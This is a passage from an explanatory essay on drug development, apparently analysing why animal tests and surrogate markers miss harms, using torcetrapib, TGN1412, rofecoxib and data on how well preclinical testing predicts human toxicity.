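Stroke is an extreme case. Ineichen and colleagues found that 5% of treatments tested in animals win approval, but the share varied widely by disease. It was 20% for cancer and 15% for disorders of muscles and bones, though each of these figures covers only about 15 treatments. For diseases of the circulatory system, which in their data include stroke, it was 1%. Those diseases accounted for 166 of the 281 treatments, which greatly lowered the overall figure. Among the other 115 treatments, about 11% won approval.

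These figures, like the 95% of treatments that never won approval, count sound and flawed treatments together, so none of them is a miss rate. Suppose two fields each test 1,000 treatments in animals, 50 of them sound, and later trials pick out the sound ones perfectly. In the first field, the animal tests pass all 50 sound treatments and 50 of the 950 flawed ones, a miss rate of 5%. In the second, they pass all 50 sound treatments and 800 of the flawed ones, a miss rate of 84%. In both fields, 50 treatments win approval and 95% do not.

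The treatments that never won approval also include many that no trial rejected. Half of those in Ineichen and colleagues' data never reached a human study. Some had failed in animals, which counts in favour of animal testing, and others may have lacked a company willing to pay for a trial.

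## Torcetrapib: a good marker and a harmful drug

Torcetrapib, a heart drug from Pfizer, greatly improved patients' cholesterol but raised their death rate. A drug can work as intended in people and still harm them. This danger is greatest between Phase II and Phase III, because Phase II trials are usually too small and short to measure a drug's effect on heart attacks or deaths. Researchers often rely on a surrogate marker, a measurement such as cholesterol that stands in for the outcome that matters to patients.

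### What blocking CETP should do

Cholesterol does not dissolve in blood, so it travels in particles of fat and protein. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) particles can lodge in artery walls and build up the plaques that cause heart attacks. High-density lipoprotein (HDL) particles carry cholesterol back towards the liver, and people with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks. So doctors came to call LDL cholesterol "bad" and HDL cholesterol "good".

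A blood protein called CETP moves cholesterol from HDL to LDL in exchange for other fats, so blocking it should leave more cholesterol in HDL and less in LDL. Genetic and animal studies gave good reason to think this would protect the heart. According to the review *Unravelling HDL*, people with genetic variants that weaken CETP tend to have higher HDL, lower LDL and less cardiovascular disease. Another review, *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*, notes that blocking CETP prevented clogged arteries in rabbits.

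The case for lowering LDL was much stronger than the case for raising HDL. In large trials, lowering LDL cholesterol by about 40 mg/dL for four to five years cut coronary events by about a fifth, according to *Randomized Evaluation of the Effects of Anacetrapib through Lipid-modification (REVEAL)*, which describes the design of a later trial. The case for HDL rested mainly on observational studies, and people with high HDL may be healthier for other reasons, such as exercising more. The genetic evidence couldn't settle whether HDL itself was protective, because weak CETP changes both HDL and LDL.

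### The trials that torcetrapib passed

In an early study of healthy volunteers, torcetrapib clearly succeeded in blocking its target, CETP, and improving cholesterol levels. It raised HDL cholesterol by up to 90% and lowered LDL cholesterol by up to 42%, according to *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events*. The highest dose blocked more than 80% of CETP's activity.

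Apolipoprotein B fell by only 26%. Each LDL particle carries one copy of this protein, so its level indicates the number of particles. The drug was partly reducing the amount of cholesterol in each particle, so the 42% fall in LDL cholesterol probably overstated its benefit.

Pfizer also ran trials that measured a marker closer to the disease, the thickness of the artery wall in the neck. In RADIANCE 1, 900 patients with an inherited form of high cholesterol took atorvastatin, a standard LDL-lowering drug, with either torcetrapib or a placebo. After two years, torcetrapib had raised HDL by 52% but made no significant difference to overall wall thickness, and one artery had thickened slightly more with the drug. Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two usual readings, by 2.8 mm Hg. RADIANCE 2, with 752 patients, also found no benefit to the arteries.

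These results came too late to influence the decision to start Phase III. In a 2007 editorial, Rader recalled that researchers presented the imaging trials only after Pfizer had announced the end of the main trial.

### ILLUMINATE

The Phase III trial, ILLUMINATE, began enrolling in August 2004. Its 15,067 patients were 45 to 75 years old and had cardiovascular disease or type 2 diabetes. All took atorvastatin, at doses meant to bring their LDL cholesterol below 100 mg/dL, and half also took torcetrapib. Pfizer planned to follow them for about four and a half years. It stopped the trial on 2 December 2006, after a median follow-up of 550 days, because more patients were dying on torcetrapib than on atorvastatin alone.

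After a year, HDL cholesterol had risen by 72% in the torcetrapib group and LDL cholesterol had fallen by 25%. Yet major cardiovascular events occurred at a rate 25% higher than with atorvastatin alone (hazard ratio 1.25, margin of error 1.09 to 1.44), and deaths from any cause at a rate 58% higher (hazard ratio 1.58, margin of error 1.14 to 2.19). Torcetrapib added about 12 cardiovascular events and 4 deaths per 1,000 patients. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* (Williams, Murthy and colleagues, 2018) puts the reported cost of the failed programme at $1 billion.

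### Was it the molecule or the theory?

Torcetrapib could have failed because the molecule did something harmful unrelated to CETP, or because blocking CETP was itself useless or dangerous. Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007) described both possibilities when the full results appeared, including the idea that blocking CETP might stop HDL from working properly.

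There is strong evidence that the molecule itself was flawed. Torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg. It also raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain salt and lose potassium, and patients' blood sodium rose while their potassium fell. The review *High-Density Lipoprotein* points out that the drug raised blood pressure in rats too. Rats have no CETP, so blocking it can't have caused the rise there.

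But higher blood pressure probably doesn't explain all the deaths. According to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010), patients whose blood pressure rose more had lower mortality than those whose blood pressure rose less. This is weak evidence, because the two groups may have differed in other ways. For example, patients who took their tablets most reliably might have had both larger rises in blood pressure and better general health. But deaths from non-cardiovascular causes also rose, and higher blood pressure is unlikely to explain those.

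Williams and colleagues measured 986 proteins in stored blood samples from 472 ILLUMINATE patients, taken before treatment and after three months. With torcetrapib, 200 proteins changed significantly, compared with 18 on atorvastatin alone. Eight of the 200 were linked to aldosterone. Many others were linked to inflammation and immunity, which fits the higher rates of infection and cancer that *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data* (Brody, Sitlani and colleagues, 2025) describes in the torcetrapib group.

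Brody and colleagues used genetic data to work out which of these proteins could have caused the harm. They first set aside 70 whose changes could be explained by the change in cholesterol. Of the rest that they could test, six affected blood pressure, but only four of those had changed in a direction that would raise it, and chance alone would produce about three. Nearly 20 years after the trial, researchers still don't know exactly how torcetrapib killed people.

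### What the later drugs showed

Four other CETP inhibitors have gone into large trials, and together they separate the two explanations fairly well.

| Drug | HDL cholesterol | LDL cholesterol | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | Up 72% | Down 25% | 25% more cardiovascular events |
| Dalcetrapib | Up about 40% | Almost unchanged | No clear effect |
| Evacetrapib | More than doubled | Down about 30% | No clear effect |
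| Anacetrapib | Doubled | Down moderately | 9% fewer coronary events |
| Obicetrapib | More than doubled | Down 33% to 36% | Not yet known; interim result expected in early 2027 |

Dalcetrapib is the clearest test of the theory that HDL cholesterol protects the heart, because it changed little else and did not raise blood pressure. If the theory were right, the drug's 40% increase in HDL should have prevented some heart attacks. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibitors and Cardiovascular Outcomes*, a pooled analysis of trials of these drugs, reports no significant link between the higher HDL and cardiovascular events. Niacin, an older drug that raises HDL by 14% to 20%, also failed to prevent events when doctors added it to a statin.

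REVEAL, the anacetrapib trial, is the best test of whether blocking CETP is dangerous. It followed 30,449 patients for a median of 4.1 years, and those on the drug had fewer coronary events. If blocking CETP were as harmful as torcetrapib, a trial of that size and length would almost certainly have detected the harm.

Anacetrapib's benefit was also about the size expected from lowering LDL alone. In the interview *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray* (Campbell, 2026), Ray, a cardiovascular researcher at Imperial College London, gave the rule of thumb that each 38 mg/dL fall in LDL cholesterol prevents about 22% of events. Anacetrapib lowered non-HDL cholesterol, which is mostly LDL, by 17 mg/dL. By that rule, events should fall by 1 − 0.78^(17/38), or about 10%. The reduction in the trial was close to that, at 9%, so doubling HDL seems to have added no benefit.

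Evacetrapib's failure is harder to explain. Its effect on LDL should have prevented some events, but the trial detected no reduction. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition Reduces Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events*, a 2022 review, attributes the failures of torcetrapib, dalcetrapib and evacetrapib to features of the individual drugs. For evacetrapib, a more likely explanation is that the trial lasted only a little over two years and that, as with torcetrapib, the fall in LDL cholesterol overstated the fall in LDL particles. Like dalcetrapib, evacetrapib is evidence against the HDL theory, and it also suggests that blocking CETP does not cause the harm seen with torcetrapib.

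*High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that side effects can't account for torcetrapib's failure, because they would have had to raise mortality by about 125% to cancel the expected benefits and still leave a net harm. This figure assumes that a 25% fall in LDL prevents 25% of deaths and that a rise of about 75% in HDL prevents 75%. If raising HDL doesn't prevent deaths, there was much less benefit for the side effects to cancel.

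Torcetrapib therefore probably had both flaws. The mistaken belief about HDL explains why the large benefit never appeared. If that had been the only flaw, the drug would still have had a small benefit from lowering LDL, so the harm most likely came from the molecule itself.

### Obicetrapib

Developers now present CETP inhibitors mainly as drugs for lowering LDL. The European Commission approved one of them, obicetrapib, in September 2026, its first approval anywhere (secwatch.observer, *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia; first approval worldwide*, 2026). The British medicines regulator, the MHRA, approved it on 26 November. The evidence of benefit came from two one-year trials, in which the drug cut LDL cholesterol by 36% and 33% (MHRA, *Obicetrapib approved to lower LDL-cholesterol in adults with primary hypercholesterolaemia*, 2026).

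Nobody yet knows whether obicetrapib prevents heart attacks. PREVAIL, a trial of more than 9,500 patients, should settle this. The drug's developer, NewAmsterdam Pharma (2026), planned an interim analysis for the last quarter of 2026 and expects the result in early 2027. The European approval requires the company to submit the final results. If PREVAIL does not stop early, it should finish by the end of 2027, according to Barchart's *NewAmsterdam Pharma Sets PREVAIL Interim Analysis for Q4 2026*.

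The early signs are good. NewAmsterdam reports 23% fewer major cardiovascular events in a pooled analysis of two Phase III trials, and attributes most of the difference to lower LDL. But the company did the analysis itself, and the trials were designed to measure cholesterol. The reduction is also surprisingly large for about a year of treatment, so some of it may be due to chance.

The European Medicines Agency's *Summary of opinion (initial authorisation)* (2026) lists high blood pressure among the most common side effects of obicetrapib. This deserves attention because torcetrapib also raised blood pressure. But high blood pressure is common among heart patients in general, and NewAmsterdam, which developed obicetrapib, describes the drug's side effects as similar to those of a placebo. If the PREVAIL trial finds a benefit in line with the fall in LDL, it will strengthen the case that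 torcetrapib's harm was specific to that molecule.

### How an accurate marker misses harm

A drug can affect patients through the marker and through other paths. Roughly:

ratio of event rates = effect through the marker × effect through all other paths

For ILLUMINATE, we can estimate the part that ran through LDL. If patients started at no more than 100 mg/dL, a 25% cut removed at most 25 mg/dL. By Ray's rule, that would multiply the event rate by about 0.85. The trial found a ratio of 1.25, so the other paths must have multiplied the rate by up to 1.47:

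1.25 = 0.85 × 1.47

The benefit of lower LDL builds up over years, so it was probably smaller after 18 months, and the second factor was somewhere between 1.25 and 1.47. A cholesterol test gives no information about that factor, however accurate it is. The 25% fall in LDL was real and probably did some good, but the drug did more harm in other ways.

LDL cholesterol is still one of the best markers in medicine. Ray points out that lowering it in five different ways has prevented cardiovascular events. Drugs that work in different ways are unlikely to share the same side benefits, so lower LDL is the best explanation. But this evidence only makes the first factor in the equation more certain, and a new molecule can still have a harmful effect that none of the older drugs had.

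A marker can also fail when the drug has no hidden harm. Pelacarsen lowers lipoprotein(a), a particle similar to LDL that human genetics implicates in heart disease. The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reported that pelacarsen cut lipoprotein(a) by 78% in more than 8,300 patients but did not reduce heart attacks, strokes and other major events. Ray still thinks the particle causes disease. He suggests that lowering it may help only some patients, such as those with even higher levels, or may need to continue for longer. If he is right, the marker measures a cause of the disease, but lowering it late in life doesn't bring the expected benefit.

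### Why a larger Phase II would not have helped

Repeating torcetrapib's Phase II trial with more patients would only have produced a more precise cholesterol figure. If the change in HDL varied between patients with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, an average rise of 72% would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points with 150 patients in each group, and about 1 point with 7,500. ILLUMINATE was in effect this larger trial, and torcetrapib would have passed if Pfizer had judged the drug by cholesterol alone.

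More patients would have helped only if researchers had also counted heart attacks and deaths for long enough. In a trial with 150 patients on torcetrapib, the drug would have caused about two extra cardiovascular events in 18 months and probably one extra death or none, too few to distinguish from chance. An 80% chance of detecting the increase in events would require following about 11,000 patients for 18 months, which would amount to a Phase III trial.

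A different marker might have revealed the harm with far fewer people. Williams and colleagues had developed a risk score based on nine blood proteins in other patients, and they applied it to the samples from ILLUMINATE. After three months, the predicted risk of a cardiovascular event or death had risen by 1.08 percentage points more with torcetrapib than with atorvastatin alone. A gap that large would be very unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.0004). The rise was smaller but still detectable among patients who never had an event.

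This retrospective test covered a single drug already known to be harmful, so it can't show how often the score would wrongly flag a safe drug or miss a harm that leaves those nine proteins unchanged. Several of the researchers also worked for SomaLogic, whose technology measures the proteins.

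## TGN1412 and rofecoxib: two kinds of missed harm

Pfizer discovered torcetrapib's harm in Phase III, before the drug went on sale. Harm can also surface earlier, when a drug is first given to people, or later, after approval. Monkeys tolerated the antibody TGN1412, but it nearly killed six volunteers in its first human trial. Merck withdrew its painkiller rofecoxib over heart attacks and strokes after tens of millions of people had taken it. Testing more monkeys would not have revealed the danger of TGN1412. Rofecoxib's harm was detectable in people, but only if enough of them took the drug for long enough.

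### Safe in monkeys

T cells are white blood cells that direct immune attacks. A T cell normally needs two signals to become active, one through its T-cell receptor, which recognises a particular invader, and one through a surface protein called CD28. TGN1412, an antibody developed by TeGenero, bound to an unusual place on CD28 and activated T cells without a signal through the receptor. In animals, antibodies of this kind mainly multiplied regulatory T cells, which restrain the immune system, so TeGenero hoped to use TGN1412 to treat autoimmune diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis.

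*TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) describes the animal tests. The antibody bound poorly to CD28 from rodents, but it bound to CD28 from two kinds of macaque about as well as to the human protein. Macaques received up to 50 mg per kilogram of body weight every week for four weeks. Their T cells multiplied, as intended, and levels of some cytokines, the proteins that immune cells use to signal to each other, rose moderately, but researchers saw no signs of toxicity.

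Sims explains in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)* how these results led to the human dose. Adjusting 50 mg/kg for body size gave a human equivalent of 16 mg/kg. The usual tenfold safety margin would have allowed 1.6 mg/kg, but TeGenero used a 160-fold margin. This set the volunteers' dose at 0.1 mg/kg, one five-hundredth of the dose the monkeys had tolerated.

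But 0.1 mg/kg was still a very active dose. In a 70 kg man it amounts to 7 mg, or a concentration of 18.7 nanomoles per litre in 2.5 litres of blood plasma. The antibody occupies half of the CD28 molecules at 1.88 nanomoles per litre, so:

share of CD28 occupied ≈ 18.7 / (18.7 + 1.88) = 91%

A more exact calculation by Sims gives 90%. That can be a reasonable starting point for a drug that blocks its target, but for one that switches on CD28, Sims suggests less than 10%, or about 0.001 mg/kg, which is a hundredth of what the volunteers received.

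### Six volunteers in London

On the morning of 13 March 2006, staff at a private research unit in the grounds of Northwick Park Hospital gave TGN1412 to six healthy men and a placebo to two others. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, who treated the six men in intensive care, describe what followed in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (2006). Headaches began after about an hour, and within 95 minutes all six men had back pain. They then developed fevers of about 40°C, and their blood pressure fell. Their immune systems were releasing huge amounts of cytokines, a reaction known as a cytokine storm.

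Within 16 hours, all six were in intensive care with failing lungs and kidneys. Their median count of lymphocytes, the group of white blood cells that includes T cells, had fallen by 97%. All six needed dialysis, and two needed ventilators. All survived, some with permanent injuries.

TeGenero had considered this danger. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) quotes a letter to the ethics committee, on company notepaper, that described the risk of a cytokine reaction as low but not zero. Staff nevertheless dosed the men ten minutes apart, so the sixth received TGN1412 an hour after the first. A two-hour wait after the first dose would probably have limited the injuries to one man. The British regulator found that the manufacturer had made the drug correctly and that staff had followed the approved plan.

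### Why the monkeys stayed well

Some scientists suspected that monkey and human CD28 differed slightly. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* compared the human protein with that of 25 macaques and found that the part outside the cell, where the antibody binds, was identical. TGN1412 also bound to monkey T cells about as well as to human ones, but it triggered a calcium signal only in the human cells.

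The likely explanation is that humans and macaques differ in which cells carry CD28. In people, the protein is present on CD4+ effector memory T cells, which have met an infection before and can release cytokines quickly. Macaques have these cells too, but without CD28, so TGN1412 could not activate them. This explanation may be incomplete. *Living in LALA land?* points out that activation also required the antibody's stem, the Fc region, and that researchers seem to have underestimated its role.

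A study of 1,000 macaques would therefore almost certainly have produced the same reassuring result. TeGenero had checked that the antibody would bind in monkeys, but not that every type of cell that can respond to it in people can also respond in monkeys. The Royal Statistical Society notes that it was surprising that the antibody seemed to act mainly on regulatory cells, because most T cells carry CD28, and that failure to investigate this may have been the root cause of the disaster.

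TGN1412 had also passed tests on human white blood cells. *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412* reports that after the trial, human cells released large amounts of cytokines when researchers fixed the antibody to a surface instead of leaving it loose in liquid. Tests on human cells could therefore reveal a danger that tests on living monkeys could not, but researchers found the right setup only once they knew which harm to look for.

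### What changed in first-in-human trials

From May 2006 the British regulator required outside expert advice before the first human trial of any antibody, or of any other new type of drug aimed at the immune system. CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports that a government-appointed expert group recommended giving the first dose of such a drug to one person and then waiting. The group also suggested testing some immune drugs first in patients rather than healthy volunteers.

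European rules on the starting dose changed too. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), which revised a 2007 version, tells companies to estimate both the highest dose that did no harm in animals and the lowest dose likely to have any effect in people. For healthy volunteers, the starting dose should normally be below the dose expected to have an effect. Companies must also justify their choice of animal, and the guideline warns that a drug may not have a similar effect in animals and people even if its target in the animal closely matches the human one.

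Most of these measures limit the damage from a misleading animal test without making the test more accurate. Sims points out that a trial that starts with a very low dose must still raise it until the drug begins to act. Under the new rules, TGN1412 might well have passed its monkey tests again, but it would probably have made one person mildly ill before anyone received a dangerous dose.

Starting with a low dose and waiting gives much less protection against slow harms. Attarwala describes fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug that several animal species had tolerated at a hundred times the human dose. A pilot study in 43 patients, who took it for two or four weeks, seemed to show no liver damage. In the 13th week of a later trial, one patient's liver began to fail. Researchers stopped the drug at once, but seven more patients developed severe liver damage. Five died, and two survived only because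 they received transplants. Researchers later gave fialuridine to infected woodchucks, which seemed well for eight weeks and began to sicken from the twelfth. Animal tests could show the harm, but the earlier ones had been too short.

### The rule of three

TGN1412 harmed six people out of six, so a single volunteer would have been enough to expose it. Rarer harms need more people, and a simple rule gives the number. Suppose a drug causes a certain injury in a share *p* of the people who take it. The chance that none of *n* people has the injury is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases:

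(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If nobody among *n* people is injured, we can be 95% confident that the true injury rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

If 60 people take a drug in a Phase I trial without injury, the limit is 3/60, so up to 5% of patients could still be at risk. The limit for any single dose is higher, because Phase I trials divide volunteers among several doses. If only six people received the top dose, the true injury rate could be as high as 39%. That figure comes from the full formula, because the shortcut is inaccurate for such small groups.

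When 3,000 people take the drug across a whole programme, the limit is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. If a million patients then use it, up to 1,000 could suffer an injury that never appeared in the trials.

These limits hold only if the people in the trial resemble later patients and take the drug for as long. The 43 patients in the fialuridine pilot study provided no evidence about week 13, so *n* was zero for estimating the risk of harm at that point.

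The rule also applies only when the injury hardly ever happens without the drug. Suppose a drug injures one person in 200 each year in a way that nothing else does. A year-long trial of 600 people on the drug has a 95% chance of producing at least one case, and doctors would probably suspect the drug. Now suppose the injury is a heart attack, which 1% of similar patients have each year anyway. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 1.5% from a rate of 1%, researchers need about 7,700 patients on the drug and 7,700 on a placebo. That trial is about 25 times as large, even though the drug injures people equally often in both cases.

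### Rofecoxib before and after approval

Older painkillers such as naproxen block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and inflammation, while blocking COX-1 can cause stomach ulcers. Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, blocks mainly COX-2. The FDA approved it on 20 May 1999.

The trials before approval were unlikely to detect a heart risk. *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data* found that their designs largely excluded people with heart disease, strokes or kidney disease. But in Western Australia in 2000, 69% of patients aged 65 and over who took arthritis medicines also took cardiovascular medicines.

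The first strong warning came from VIGOR, a trial Merck ran to show that rofecoxib was easier on the stomach. It compared 50 mg of rofecoxib a day with naproxen in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Rofecoxib roughly halved the number of serious stomach and gut injuries, according to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*. But about 20 patients on rofecoxib (0.5%) had heart attacks, compared with about 4 on naproxen (0.1%). The FDA received these results in June 2000.

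Merck's researchers suggested that naproxen had protected the heart, as aspirin does, and that rofecoxib had done no harm. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether they were right. The FDA added a warning to the label in April 2002, and doctors kept prescribing the drug.

The answer came from APPROVe, a three-year, placebo-controlled trial of whether rofecoxib prevents bowel polyps, which used a dose no more than half of VIGOR's. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* recounts that in September 2004 the trial showed more heart attacks and strokes in patients who had taken rofecoxib for over 18 months. Merck withdrew the drug the same month.

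*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* puts the excess in APPROVe at 16 heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients with no history of cardiovascular disease, or about 5 per 1,000 a year over three years. At that rate, rofecoxib would have caused only about two extra events among the number of people that the international guideline for long-term drugs expects to be treated for six months or more.

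The same paper multiplies the excess by the more than 80 million people who used rofecoxib to get a possible 1.3 million extra cardiovascular events. That is probably too high, because it assumes everyone took the drug for as long as the trial patients did, and many people take painkillers for only a few weeks. But patients who already had heart disease may have faced a larger excess than those in the trial.

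### When was the risk knowable?

No placebo-controlled trial had proved the harm before 2004, which is a fair point in Merck's defense, but critics date the warning much earlier. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, researchers raised concerns in 2001, and a 2002 analysis that included unpublished VIGOR data from FDA reports found a statistically significant increase in serious cardiovascular events. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* says scientists urged the FDA to require more safety trials, but the agency asked only for label changes.

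The VIGOR figures support the critics. If the two drugs had carried the same risk, a split of 24 heart attacks as uneven as 20 to 4 would occur in fewer than 2 of every 1,000 trials. So by June 2000 there was almost certainly a real difference, and the dispute was about which drug had caused it. For naproxen's protection to explain the whole difference, it would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks, or at least about 40% after allowing for the small numbers. Aspirin, the standard preventive drug, prevents perhaps a quarter. Harm from rofecoxib was therefore the more likely explanation four years before the withdrawal, though the size of that harm was very uncertain.

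Some of the evidence was also incomplete. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an article critical of industry-sponsored ghostwriting, reports that the published results of ADVANTAGE, another Merck trial of rofecoxib, left out some participants' deaths. The trial paper's first author said that Merck had written the first draft and supplied the cardiovascular data.

Reports from ordinary use were unlikely to settle whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks. *Early Identification* cites an estimate that doctors and patients fail to report more than 90% of serious drug reactions. A doctor who saw a heart attack in an elderly patient with arthritis also had little reason to blame a painkiller.

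### How many human toxicities do animal studies foresee?

TGN1412 is an extreme case, so it can't show how often animal studies miss a harm. The best-known estimate comes from Olson and colleagues, who in 2000 surveyed 12 drug companies about 150 compounds that had caused 221 toxicities in people. *Animal to human translation* reports that animal studies had predicted 71% of these toxicities. Studies in non-rodents such as dogs and monkeys predicted 63%, and studies in rodents predicted 43%.

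On these figures, non-rodents missed 37% of the toxicities and rodents missed 57%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 21%, but both missed 29%. Their misses therefore seem to be correlated, as we would expect from the Scannell and Bosley model.

The survey started from toxicities seen in people, so it can't show how often animal tests give false alarms. It also leaves out drugs that companies dropped because of the animal results, which probably makes animal tests look worse than they are. Suppose animal studies reveal the danger of 80 out of 100 harmful drugs, and companies drop 50 of those 80. Of the 50 harmful drugs that reach people, 30 had shown their danger in animals, so the survey would find a detection rate of 60% when the true rate is 80%.

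Later studies mostly give lower figures. Tamaki and colleagues found that animal data could predict 48% of 1,256 adverse reactions to 142 drugs approved in Japan. These drugs were safe enough to win approval, so the sample probably lacked many of the most predictable toxicities. The IQ Consortium, an association of drug companies, analyzed 182 drugs and also found that animal tests predicted 48% of human toxicities.

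The IQ Consortium also reported that when animals showed no toxicity of a given kind, people showed none 86% of the time. Liu and Fan (2026), in *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans*, describe this as strong prediction, but most of the 86% comes from the base rate. Filipova and colleagues give the other figures needed to check it. Animals stayed clear of a toxicity in 84% of the cases where people did, and when animals did show one, people showed it 43% of the time. These numbers fit together only if people were free of the toxicity in about 80% of all cases. Using the odds rule:

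odds of no harm after a clean animal result = (80 / 20) × (84 / 52) = 6.5 to 1, or 87%

A clean animal result therefore raised the chance of safety only from about 80% to 87%.

Results from much larger datasets are similar. Liu and Fan, who work for Johnson & Johnson, compared animal and human findings for 7,565 drugs. For conventional small-molecule drugs, a positive finding in animals could greatly raise the odds of the same effect in people, by a factor of about 20 for rash and 16 for neutropenia, a shortage of infection-fighting white blood cells. A clean result usually reduced the odds by a factor of less than three, and often hardly at all. *Recent efforts to elucidate the scientific validity of animal-based drug tests* reports that an earlier analysis of more than 3,000 drugs reached the same conclusion about clean results. The paper's author had long argued this point.

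This asymmetry matters because companies proceed to human trials when a drug looks safe in animals. It is also one argument for adding tests on human cells, such as organ chips. But some animal warnings that look like false alarms may be correct. *Pre-clinical animal models are poor predictors of human toxicities* found a poor match between animal results and Phase I trials for 108 cancer drugs, and gives the small size of those trials as one possible reason.

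### Flaws found after approval

Safety problems often emerge after a drug is approved, though withdrawals like rofecoxib's are unusual. In 2017 Downing and colleagues reported that 71 (32%) of the 222 new drugs the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 had later safety events. Entwistle and colleagues report that the most common event was a new boxed warning, the most prominent warning on an American drug label. They also cite an estimate that a drug has a 20% chance of acquiring a boxed warning or being withdrawn for safety reasons within 25 years.

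A drug that needs a new warning can still be a safe and effective treatment, so Downing and colleagues' 32% does not mean that a third of approvals were wrong. The warning may tell doctors to test a patient's liver, avoid a certain combination of medicines or choose another drug for people with heart disease. *Early Identification* reports that about 4% of new drugs are eventually withdrawn for serious harms.

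Cancer drugs show the difference. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* followed 52 drugs that the FDA had approved early, on preliminary evidence of benefit. Of these, 36 had a later safety action, but only two left the market for safety reasons. The FDA later gave full approval to 33 of the drugs, 26 of which had new safety actions. For a patient with advanced cancer, a drug with a newly discovered risk can still be worth taking.

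Some harms are also too rare for trials of a practical size to reveal. By the rule of three, ruling out a harm to one patient in 10,000 would require testing each drug on about 30,000 people. If regulators insisted on this, patients would wait years longer for useful drugs. A regulator can make a reasonable decision on the available evidence and still approve a drug with a rare danger.

New warnings also accumulate because more people take a drug for longer. *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* found that antibodies acquired boxed warnings at a rate of 3.4% a year. In most cases, the label had already carried a milder warning about the same problem, typically for more than three years. Boxed warnings about problems not already on the label appeared at a rate of 0.9% a year.

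Counts of safety actions can also miss real flaws. Rofecoxib's risk became undeniable because Merck happened to test it against a placebo for three years to see whether it prevented bowel polyps, and few painkillers go through such a trial.

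## Three attempts to tighten the early checks

Drug companies have known about many of these weaknesses for decades and have tried to correct some of them, but it is hard to tell how far they succeeded. Missing fewer flaws early should reduce failures in later trials, but so will pursuing less risky ideas, and a company that fixes one kind of flaw may then see its drugs fail because of another. Laboratory tests of absorption, a reform of research at AstraZeneca and the use of human genetics to choose targets have produced enough data for at least a partial answer.

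### Absorption and metabolism

A drug taken as a tablet must cross the gut wall, get past the liver and stay in the blood long enough to act. In 2004 Kola and Landis reported that failures in these steps, called pharmacokinetic problems, caused about 40% of clinical failures in 1991 but less than 10% in 2000, according to Filipova and colleagues' reply to Groenen. A 2009 slide from Japan's health ministry (MHLW), *開発候補化合物の開発中止理由*, shows a similar shift. Pharmacokinetics was the main reason for stopping a drug in 1991, and by 2000 companies were stopping a larger share for safety.

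*Tracking drug safety from the ground up*, in Drug Discovery & Development, attributes the change to better laboratory and animal models, although the similar percentages it gives are for preclinical failures, not clinical ones. Chemists can add a molecule to human liver enzymes and time how quickly it disappears, or measure how much of it crosses a layer of human gut cells. These tests have a big advantage over most models of disease because the enzymes in the dish are the ones that will break down the drug in the patient. A few blood samples from a Phase I trial then show whether the prediction was right. Researchers can make this comparison for every drug, whatever disease it treats, so they can find and correct a bad test quickly.

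The fall in this cause's share of failures, from 40% to 10%, is too large to be explained by a rise in other failures alone. About nine in ten drugs that entered trials failed, so 40% of failures is about 36 of every 100 drugs, and 10% is at most 10 of every 100. Some of the fall may reflect differences between the drugs of 1991 and those of 2000, but the miss rate for this kind of flaw probably fell a great deal.

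The overall success rate did not rise. In the averages by decade that Filipova and colleagues compiled, 88% of drugs failed in the 1990s and 91% in the 2000s. Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. Kola and Landis found that 11% of drugs succeeded at ten American and European companies between 1991 and 2000. Suppose that rate held in 1991, when 36 of every 100 drugs failed for pharmacokinetic reasons. Of the other 64, 11 succeeded, or 17%. If better tests had replaced 27 of the 36 with drugs as good as those 64, the results would have been:

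| Per 100 drugs entering trials | Before | Expected after |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacokinetic failures | 36 | 9 |
| Other failures | 53 | 75 |
| Successes | 11 | 16 |

Removing three-quarters of the failures from the most common cause would add only about five successes per 100 drugs, because most of the replacement drugs would fail for some other reason.

Even those five didn't appear. Groenen argues that the failures moved elsewhere, a possibility Kola and Landis had raised but not shown. If a drug never reaches the right tissue, researchers can't tell whether its target was a good one, so poor absorption may have hidden many bad targets. Once chemists fixed the absorption, drugs aimed at those targets could fail in Phase II instead. Later figures fit this account. Among 410 drugs that entered trials between 2000 and 2009, lack of efficacy caused 54% of failures in Phase II and 52% in Phase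 III, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Reasons for Clinical Failures by Phase* (2013).

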